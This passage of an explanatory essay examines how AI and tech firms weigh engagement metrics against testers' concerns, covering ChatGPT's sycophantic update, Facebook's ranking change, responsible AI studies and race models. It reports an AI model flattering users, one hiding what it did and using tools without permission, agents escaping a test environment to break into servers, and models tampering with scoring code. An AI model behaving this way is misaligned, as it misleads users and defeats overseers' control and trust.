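Most flagged updates are still fine, though. A company that cancelled every launch its testers felt uneasy about would throw away a lot of good work. Lambert points out that slightly weird models are common and that testers find it very hard to tell what is wrong with them. A 40% chance of a serious fault is a strong reason to spend several days investigating before deciding whether to launch or cancel.

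### A quick rollback to another flattering model

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. One mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious reports, including one that the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

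The rollback restored a version from late March called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly said the same of "the last couple of" updates. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so measured improvements helped to decide the repair as well as the launch. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody can attribute those cases to HH, which was available for only a few days, but GG stayed the default after the rollback.

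Some respected people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees and calls it a training and evaluation error, partly because leading researchers who train models' behaviour had told him they were not thinking about keeping users on the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025, the product team had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure. Both accounts could be right, because HH could have been chosen partly for the return visits it produced even if the researchers had not aimed for them.

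### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In the May account, OpenAI said the launch was the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' spot checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

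Outsiders could not tell at first whether OpenAI had followed through. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief, written by four former US government technologists, notes that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It was also unclear who had approved the April update, or what score would have been bad enough to stop it.

The next default model, GPT-5, came out that August and was less validating. Researchers at Stanford and MIT found that it handled mental health crises better, but some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This renewed the pressure to improve one of the measures that had favoured HH, though it didn't break any promise.

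Better evidence came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI was releasing models rapidly at the time. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

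OpenAI seems to have kept part of its promise. As of early 2025 it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress, but deception has now helped to stop a launch. The harder part of the promise was to act on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it, so OpenAI's measurements also supported cancelling the launch. The cancellation therefore does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that passed every test but made its testers uneasy. If it has quietly held such a model back, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

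### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The testers at OpenAI could offer little more than an impression. Facebook staff who objected to a change in the feed spent two years gathering evidence, but their main proposal was still refused. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported this in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drawing on internal company documents.

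In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and told users to expect to spend less time on Facebook. Employees also discussed a second motive, the company's fear that people might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017.

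Facebook measured the change with a points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned thirty, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. In the feed team's example, the insulting post outscored the one about the school budget at this ratio of thirty likes to one comment.

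The change worked by its own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

When Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had declined in quality. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, those comments earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Peretti had an interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half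 of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took up the complaint and concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. They also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

An internal report in April 2019 added evidence from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints. These are the parties' own explanations, and parties that had become more negative had a reason to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite the security company Constella Intelligence's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan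 independence in autumn 2017. The increase is weak evidence about the ranking, because the conflict itself would have made people angrier.

Data scientists proposed several fixes. In April 2019, one suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The integrity team, which worked on the quality of content, later focused on "downstream MSI". This part of the ranking promoted a post if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing its influence on civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

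In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it, but the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

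Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the *Journal* that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. He said Facebook made the 2021 change because, for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. Andy Stone, a spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. This is true, but Stone did not address the researchers' narrower claim that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material.

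### What would have had to differ

OpenAI's testers raised their concern before launch, when waiting would have delayed the release by days, but most of Facebook's evidence arrived after launch. By then publishers and parties had adapted to the new ranking, and the company was judging further changes by their effect on meaningful social interactions (MSI), so reversing the change meant giving up gains it had already made.

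The two companies also had different needs. OpenAI needed a way to test the Model Behavior team's concerns before the launch date. The team could have written a hundred weak business plans and worrying personal confessions, given them to HH and the older model, and asked people who didn't know which model had produced each answer to rate the answers for flattery. That might have taken a week. It would have worked only if somebody had the authority to postpone the launch and the company had agreed on what to do with a bad result.

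Another study would probably have made less difference at Facebook, which already had user surveys, an analysis of reshared posts and a tested fix. Its data scientists had measured the harm, but the company gave MSI priority. For their judgement to count, Zuckerberg would have had to decide how much MSI he would give up for a given reduction in false or hateful posts. He refused any material loss, so that amount was close to zero. This casts serious doubt on the idea that ethical concerns will get a fair hearing once somebody expresses them in numbers.

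Both cases are known because something went wrong and the company or its employees disclosed it. Nobody has counted the launches where testers' worries proved unfounded, or those that a manager quietly postponed because a colleague seemed troubled. Two known failures therefore cannot establish how often companies follow metrics over human judgement, or how often they should. Both also involve consumer products with enormous audiences, where a company can measure engagement within days. A team making hospital software may have far less data to weigh against a doctor's doubts.

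The people with doubts were not entirely right either. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less effusive, some users felt that they had lost a friend. A test for flattery can show that one model praises people more than another, but the company still has to decide how much warmth is good for users. Those who miss the old model deserve as much say in that decision as the staff who thought it seemed off.

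## What do companies reward, and who can stop a launch?

Facebook's data scientists could measure harm, but Zuckerberg decided how much engagement the company would give up to reduce it. To find out whether other companies work this way, researchers have mostly asked employees. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) brings together 161 studies of how people in industry handle fairness, privacy, safety and similar matters in AI systems.

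They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed work, published by August 2025, whose authors had studied people in industry directly. They then read every paper without help from AI and sorted the findings into themes.

More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible AI work less priority than the rest of AI development. Companies assign engineers to model development first, which leaves few skilled people to test for bias. Ethics staff have to fit their work into product teams' timetables, and some find they have time only for superficial checks. Leaders often resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees burn out, and others avoid responsible AI work because they can get more resources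 elsewhere.

Start-ups fare worse, since many are struggling to survive. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and companies outside the technology industry. One company retrained its model each time it collected more videos of dogs, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. It could not afford to train the model several times and keep the best version, as a large company would. But Hopkins and Booth found that individual employees in smaller organisations generally had more power to make decisions. An engineer at a start-up may therefore be able to stop a launch but lack the money for the test she needs to decide whether to do so.

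Deng and colleagues also found progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness relevant to their work, and some discovered bias by accident or started testing for it after talking to a colleague. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with dedicated roles and routine procedures for fairness testing, and some teams now look for bias while they are still defining the problem. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. For some employees, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets.

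A company can do all this and still launch over its ethics staff's objections, so the progress does not contradict the complaints about priority. But the evidence for both is mostly what people told interviewers. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), three observed and questioned people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Many interviewees do responsible AI work themselves, and specialists in any field tend to think their work deserves more money. The figure of 120 counts papers, so it can't be read as a share of companies.

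The reviewers have a stake in the field, since all nine have written papers that met their criteria and five work at Microsoft. They note that few of the studies concern generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and they recommend research on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The review is good evidence that the complaint is common and has lasted for years, but it offers much less evidence about how many products would change if companies gave the work more staff and time.

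### Promotions depend on shipping

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an early study, describes what happened when companies did not reward responsible AI work at all. It draws on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them did this work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. In several companies, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch.

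Most of these organisations reacted to outside pressure, above all bad press. Staff learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. They also had to report their results in product teams' measures, such as clicks, new users and the rate at which customers left. Those measures often did not fit the work, and some interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none.

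Product managers are directly involved because they set priorities and prepare products for release. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. One interviewee, whom they call Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Anyone who stops a product without telling the team how to proceed can therefore also hurt a colleague's chances of promotion.

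Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the feed team's manager thinks the new comment weight has a 20% chance of doing serious harm and, if it does, a 10% chance that anyone will trace the harm to her decision. Her risk of blame is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If she considered only her own career, she would launch unless being blamed would hurt it more than 50 times as much as the launch would help it. She may well care about the people in those comment threads, but she acts against her own interests each time she delays a launch for their sake.

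*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports the same pressure from interviews with AI practitioners, who described employers that rewarded fast delivery over reflection. One interviewee, however, described ethics checks that worked well inside an agile process. The dissertation adds little weight because it gives the number of interviewees as nine in most places but ten in a table and eleven in one passage.

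When Smith and colleagues asked what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, 77% of survey respondents chose a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like, 46% a lack of resources or tools, and 37% a lack of incentives. But clarity and incentives are connected. Companies set numerical targets and deadlines for growth because they intend to judge people by them, and a company that meant to reward responsible work would likewise have to define it.

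### What goes with responsible practice

About 80% of the respondents said that they had adopted at least one responsible practice. The most common was protecting data privacy, at 47%. The least common was adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, at 14%. Smith and colleagues used logistic regression to see how eight such practices varied with conditions at work, after allowing for the size of the company and its industry. The results are odds ratios. If a share p of people do something, the odds are

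odds = p / (1 − p)

and an odds ratio of 2 means that the odds are twice as high among people whose workplace has the condition.

| Condition at work | Odds ratios across the eight practices |
|---|---|
| Leaders committed to responsible AI | 1.94 to 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data) to 7.06 (ethics training) |
| A policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) to 14.44 (adversarial testing) |
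| Clear incentives | Significant for six practices, but not for protecting data or for transparency |

Smith and colleagues describe the highest odds ratio, 14.44, as making a practice up to fourteen times more likely, which overstates the difference. If 5% of people do adversarial testing where there is no policy, the odds are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 14.44 gives about 72 to 95, or 43%. That is nearly nine times as many people, which is still a very large difference. The increase is smaller for common practices with lower ratios. If 40% of people protect data without any principles to guide them, an odds ratio of 1.83 raises the figure to 55%.

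None of this shows that writing a policy would lead staff to test their models. A company may write its policy because its staff already do. Each respondent also reported both the conditions and the practices, and someone who cares about responsible AI is more likely to notice both. Only half of the respondents were product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Google funded the research.

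The result for incentives is still plausible. One person can read a supplier's terms of service and decide not to paste customer data into a chatbot, but an audit takes several people's time, which somebody has to approve. It makes sense that audits would depend more on what the company rewards. This suggests that an engineer on the feed team who is worried about the comment weight can ask questions about the model without much support, but probably cannot get approval for a month of work on who loses reach.

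### When everybody expects somebody else to ask

Ethicists and engineers in earlier studies saw product managers as the people who decide. But the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. Some assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with the ethics. One said he trusted that his colleagues had approved a product because so many teams were involved before it reached the market.

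More people can therefore mean less scrutiny. At the insurance company whose pipeline turned addresses into a substitute for race, suppose an engineer would raise the problem half the time if she knew nobody else would check that step. Now suppose a product manager, a lawyer and an ethics reviewer also see it, and each of the four has only a 10% chance of raising it because the others are there. If they decide independently, the chance that anyone speaks up is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, down from 50% with the engineer alone. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how this process ends inside organisations, with so many roles sharing responsibility that nobody has to answer for the result.

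Responsibility also passes between companies. An AI product may combine one firm's data, another's model and a third's software. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about such supply chains for a 2023 study. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports their finding that people take responsibility for the component they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Hopkins and Booth's interviewees tended to leave responsibility to customers and to experts in the field where the model would be used. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), even developers who wanted to prevent harm ultimately placed the main responsibility on users.

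Customers often know less than the supplier about how a model works, while the supplier may never see the data that would reveal a problem. A bank that buys a model to score loan applicants might have the records needed to check it for bias but no way to find out how it was trained. Few companies keep records that follow a product through the whole supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

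Developers give many reasons why a harm is not their concern. Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022), in *Not in my AI*, interviewed 40 people who built predictive tools for American health care between July 2019 and July 2020. The researchers did not ask directly about responsibility, but the subject came up in discussions of harms and benefits. Some developers accepted that AI could harm patients but said their own product was different. Others said that clinicians made the final decision, that harm came from misuse, that regulation would prevent harm, or that current medical practice was worse.

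Nichol and colleagues call these statements moral disengagement, psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards. They do not claim that this was happening in the developers' minds, and that caution is justified because some of the statements may be true. Current practice sometimes is worse, and a clinician who ignores a bad prediction does protect the patient. But developers need to check such claims. Watching doctors use the tool on a busy ward, for example, would give a developer good reason to say that doctors make the decision. Without such a check, the developer is only assuming it.

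A different group of developers, with almost no overlap, accepted responsibility. One had worked on software that decides insurance claims and said colleagues outside the team did not really understand where its threshold should be, which left the choice to the data scientist. The data scientist preferred paying claims to denying them and would tune the model accordingly. Another developer had steered analysts away from predicting patients' costs. But few described taking such steps, and some felt unable to prevent misuse by customers. The study cannot establish why the groups differed, and all the interviewees came from one industry, where it is easy to picture the people at risk.

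Dividing responsibility is often sensible, since few engineers can judge whether a pricing rule is legal. It goes wrong when each person handles one part of a question and nobody is responsible for the whole. Many companies have hired ethics staff partly to take on that responsibility, but unless those staff can also change the product, they are held responsible for problems they can't fix.

### What authority do ethics staff have?

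For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 engineers, managers and researchers in the United States between February and July 2023. The interviewees worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to other businesses.

At a company with ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, one applied scientist joined a major product launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Other interviewees had trouble even examining the products. Product teams sometimes kept launch dates secret, and one team gave ethics staff no access to a version that matched what users would see, so the staff could audit it only by writing a program that collected its outputs from outside.

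Ethics staff had more success getting companies to measure problems than to fix them. At some companies, they added fairness measures to the A/B testing system so that engineers would see them beside the business results. This makes the measures hard to miss, but one interviewee pointed out that it does not make anyone act on them. Fixes are harder to get because, unlike measurements, they may require the product team to drop a feature or delay a launch.

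In one negotiation over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system. Interviewees at different companies also said that problems reported in the news after a release had been known beforehand but had not been a high enough priority to fix.

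Many of the interviewees did not want the final say and saw their job as giving product teams good information. One thought product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. This position is reasonable, because ethics staff can be wrong and may not know what users would lose if a feature disappeared. An ethics officer with a veto might also get as little blame for blocking good launches as the feed team's manager gets for harmful ones, and would then have an incentive to block anything doubtful.

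Even so, advice that a product team can ignore without consequence is a weak safeguard. Ahlawat and colleagues found that at companies with more established programmes, product teams had to document their tests, and named people approved each stage of the release. Senior leaders asked whether a team had picked only its best results. Essential changes had to be made before launch, while others could wait for a later version. Because teams expected the review, they thought about possible harms in advance. The approach still depends on who decides which changes are essential, and several interviewees described product teams that chose quick patches over repairs to the underlying model. One company rushed to add a list of blocked words before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

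Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that other considerations could not override. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and they were not asked to run a business under such a rule. A company with thousands of employees would probably launch very little if any one of them could permanently stop a launch.

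Lawyers came closest to having a veto. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. Ethics staff also gained power in emergencies, such as elections or public scandals, when companies feared embarrassment and let them change a model quickly. Some of these changes stayed in place, but the staff lost their extra authority once the emergency passed.

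### Losing the job

Ethics staff who want to oppose a launch also have to consider whether they will keep their jobs. Ahlawat and colleagues found that teams depended on the support of particular executives and were vulnerable when money was short. Several interviewees lost their jobs before or after taking part. One person was informally continuing some of a dismissed colleague's work with the help of volunteers. Four years earlier, Rakova and colleagues had found many people working this way.

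In March 2023, while these interviews were under way, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product teams turn the company's AI principles into designs. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, but the layoffs removed people who could have questioned a particular design while engineers were still working on it.

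An ethics team that feels insecure and has to prove its worth will favour problems that affect many users or that it can fix quickly. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described doing this deliberately. This is a sensible way for a small staff to help many people, but a serious problem for a small group may have to wait until the team feels secure, which may never happen.

In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised the question of job security again. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate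 interests before safety.

Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. The company had brought in METR to investigate an incident it disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

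OpenAI did not say what the three had shared or which rule they had broken, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to keep some information even from an assessor it has invited in. The researchers also wrote that the way people talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at OpenAI. This too is their account, but it is plausible whoever was right about the policies, because employees who cannot tell when helping an assessor becomes a breach of confidence are safer saying less.

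### The business case for ethics

Since ethics staff rarely have the power to insist, they usually try to persuade the company that ethics is good for business. Deng and colleagues describe arguments that responsible products may protect a company's reputation, please its customers or reduce the risk of fines and lawsuits. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that dealing with a problem before launch costs less than dealing with it afterwards.

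This argument works. Deng and colleagues report that work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the prospect of breaking a law did the most to change what a product team did. Product quality is another useful argument, because a chatbot that invents facts is both a risk to the public and a poor product. An engineer who gets a fairness improvement approved by calling it a gain in accuracy still helps the people whom the old model treated badly.

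Ethics work runs into trouble when it conflicts with profit. A manager who worked mainly on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get such work started if it strongly conflicted with product goals and there was no near-term legal risk. The researchers call the ethics work that still gets done "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, a first version with only the features it needs to be released. At some companies, ethics teams had shifted so far towards legal compliance that they had little time for other aims, such as giving users more control.

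Small groups do badly under this approach. Suppose 1% of users rely on the feed for local news, and a change makes them 10% more active. If they were as active as everyone else to begin with, total activity rises by only 0.1%, which the feed team's two-week test, with its margin of 0.3 percentage points, would probably miss. One engineer in Ahlawat and colleagues' study wanted to promote local civic content, but the product team resisted because such a small part of the platform would not affect its main goals.

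Customer demand also doesn't reflect the interests of people who are not customers. An employer that buys software to score job applicants can complain or take its money elsewhere, but an applicant with a low score cannot. Suppose correcting the scores would cost the supplier $1 million, save it $400,000 in expected fines and lost sales, and spare applicants $3 million in lost wages. The correction is worth making if everyone's interests count, but the supplier would lose $600,000 by making it, so an ethics officer who has only ever argued from the company's interests would have no argument for it.

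Reducing a company's risk can make things worse for other people. Executives at one social media company wanted to cut civic and political content across the platform to make it more entertaining, and staff had to point out that some of this content was valuable. Another interviewee described systems that blocked or changed outputs containing words for particular identities. This protects a company from offensive outputs but can also make those groups disappear from the product.

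Critics call some corporate ethics work "ethics washing", meaning that companies use it to appear ethical and protect their reputations without changing their decisions. Deng and colleagues cite studies of companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. A small number of studies in finance, hiring and health care found that companies formally required fairness tests but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do them properly.

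Smith and colleagues point out that no practice is ethics washing in itself. A list of principles is easy to write and easy to ignore, but some of their interviewees found that principles helped them justify slowing down when leaders were known to take them seriously. An expensive audit is no better than a list of principles if nobody would have acted on a bad result. What matters is whether the work ever changes a decision, which outsiders can rarely see. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could see that the company's tests had affected a launch. When a company goes ahead with a launch, they usually cannot tell whether its ethics staff had no objection or had one that nobody acted on.

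Deng and colleagues do not recommend giving up the business case, and the people who use it have few alternatives. But it works best for changes that a well-run company would have reason to make anyway. Other changes require someone with authority to accept a loss for the sake of people who may never know about it, and executives will find that harder if they expect a rival to launch first.

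## Does competition between companies force the pace?

Executives often justify a quick launch by pointing to a rival. They say the company would prefer to go slower, but that a rival would gain if it did. If that is true, the company would take more time when its rivals did the same, whereas a company that simply wants this quarter's revenue would hurry even without rivals.

Suppose the feed team's manager would like to test the new comment weight for two months, long enough for someone to read the threads and visit the tenants' group. She allows only two weeks because she expects a rival app to win over users during a longer test. If the rival also ran two-month tests, neither app would gain an advantage and both managers would be happier, but neither manager can arrange this alone.

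### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses its precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

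A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two companies with μ = 1 and e = 0.8, neither of which knows how capable either one is. If both take complete precautions, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If one company cuts its precautions to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff becomes 0.595 × 0.9 + 0.405 × 0.2, or about 0.617. So it makes the cut. The other company has the same reason to cut, and once both are at 0.9, each expects only 0.54. They are now worse off than when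 they started, but each would still gain by cutting further. With n teams, the cuts stop at

s = μ/(en) = 1/(0.8 × 2) = 0.625

Below that level, the extra risk of disaster outweighs the better chance of winning. The companies end up with a 37.5% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.375 each, although both would have preferred to stay at 0.6.

The result changes with what companies know about each other's capability. A company that knows only its own capability takes more precautions when it is strong and fewer when it is weak. If every company knows every other's capability, the leader's level of precautions equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. When e is 0.8, a leader that is 0.4 ahead sets its precautions at 0.5, and one that is 0.1 ahead sets them at 0.125. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake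 it.

With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two companies, e = 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Five companies, e = 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. AI companies know a lot about their rivals' capabilities because they all publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products the day they are released.

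More companies usually make the race more dangerous. When nobody knows any team's capability, a small cut in precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut makes a disaster more likely only if that team wins, which happens less often as teams are added (a fifth of the time with five teams). The effect can reverse when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

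The model assumes a single finish line, one winner and precautions that always slow development. It also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the company that causes it as for anyone else, so a company without rivals would take full precautions. These assumptions fit a social media feed badly, because it has no finish line and the people who suffer in a nastier comment thread are mostly users, whom a platform could neglect even without competitors. They fit the most advanced AI better, at least if its builders believe that an accident would ruin them too. The model shows how rivalry could push careful companies into taking risks that none of them wants, but evidence is needed to establish whether this happens.

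### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, citing eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), which relays the report, testers had six months with GPT-4 and found concerning capabilities only after two months. Some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One tester called this "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

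Such a cut could make testers much more likely to miss a dangerous capability. As a rough calculation, suppose they take two months on average to find a particular capability, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months, but only an 11% chance within a week.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former employee criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development, and OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. If automation made the testers in the example five times as fast, their chance of finding the capability in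 a week would rise to 44%. To match six months of the old testing, they would have to be about 26 times as fast.

METR, one of the outside testers, wrote in its report on o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with simple software around it, and that more effort might have drawn out better performance. OpenAI wrote in its system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, that METR's work lasted 15 days. In that time, METR caught o3 cheating on a task that asked it to make a program run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the code that measured its score. A short test can still find problems, but it leaves testers unsure what they would have found with more time.

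The *Financial Times*'s sources blamed the hurry on competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. Testers can see how little time they have, but they may not know why. OpenAI had also gained experience and better tools since GPT-4, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

Public accounts from 2026 give more detail about what testers could access than about how much time they had. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model and one that showed its raw reasoning. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Someone has to read what the model did and decide what counts as cheating, so testers may get less done in 15 days with a model like this than they did with o3.

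Also in June, a US executive order asked companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). OpenAI said it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Thirty days is twice as long as METR had with o3 and a sixth of the time testers had with GPT-4, but it is a maximum, and it applies to government reviewers. Outsiders can't tell whether testing has become longer or shorter since April 2025 unless companies publish how long their own staff and outside testers had with each model.

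Testing time also depends on the product. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and the company could never recall. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing how OpenAI had estimated the worst that people could do with the model, and *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company changed its methods in response. Competition did not prevent that review, perhaps because a mistake would so clearly be permanent.

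### Safety policies that mention rivals

Companies have also written competition into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the tests and safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, the company added that it may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this addition. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

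In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It still says it would delay development in some circumstances, chiefly if it were ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

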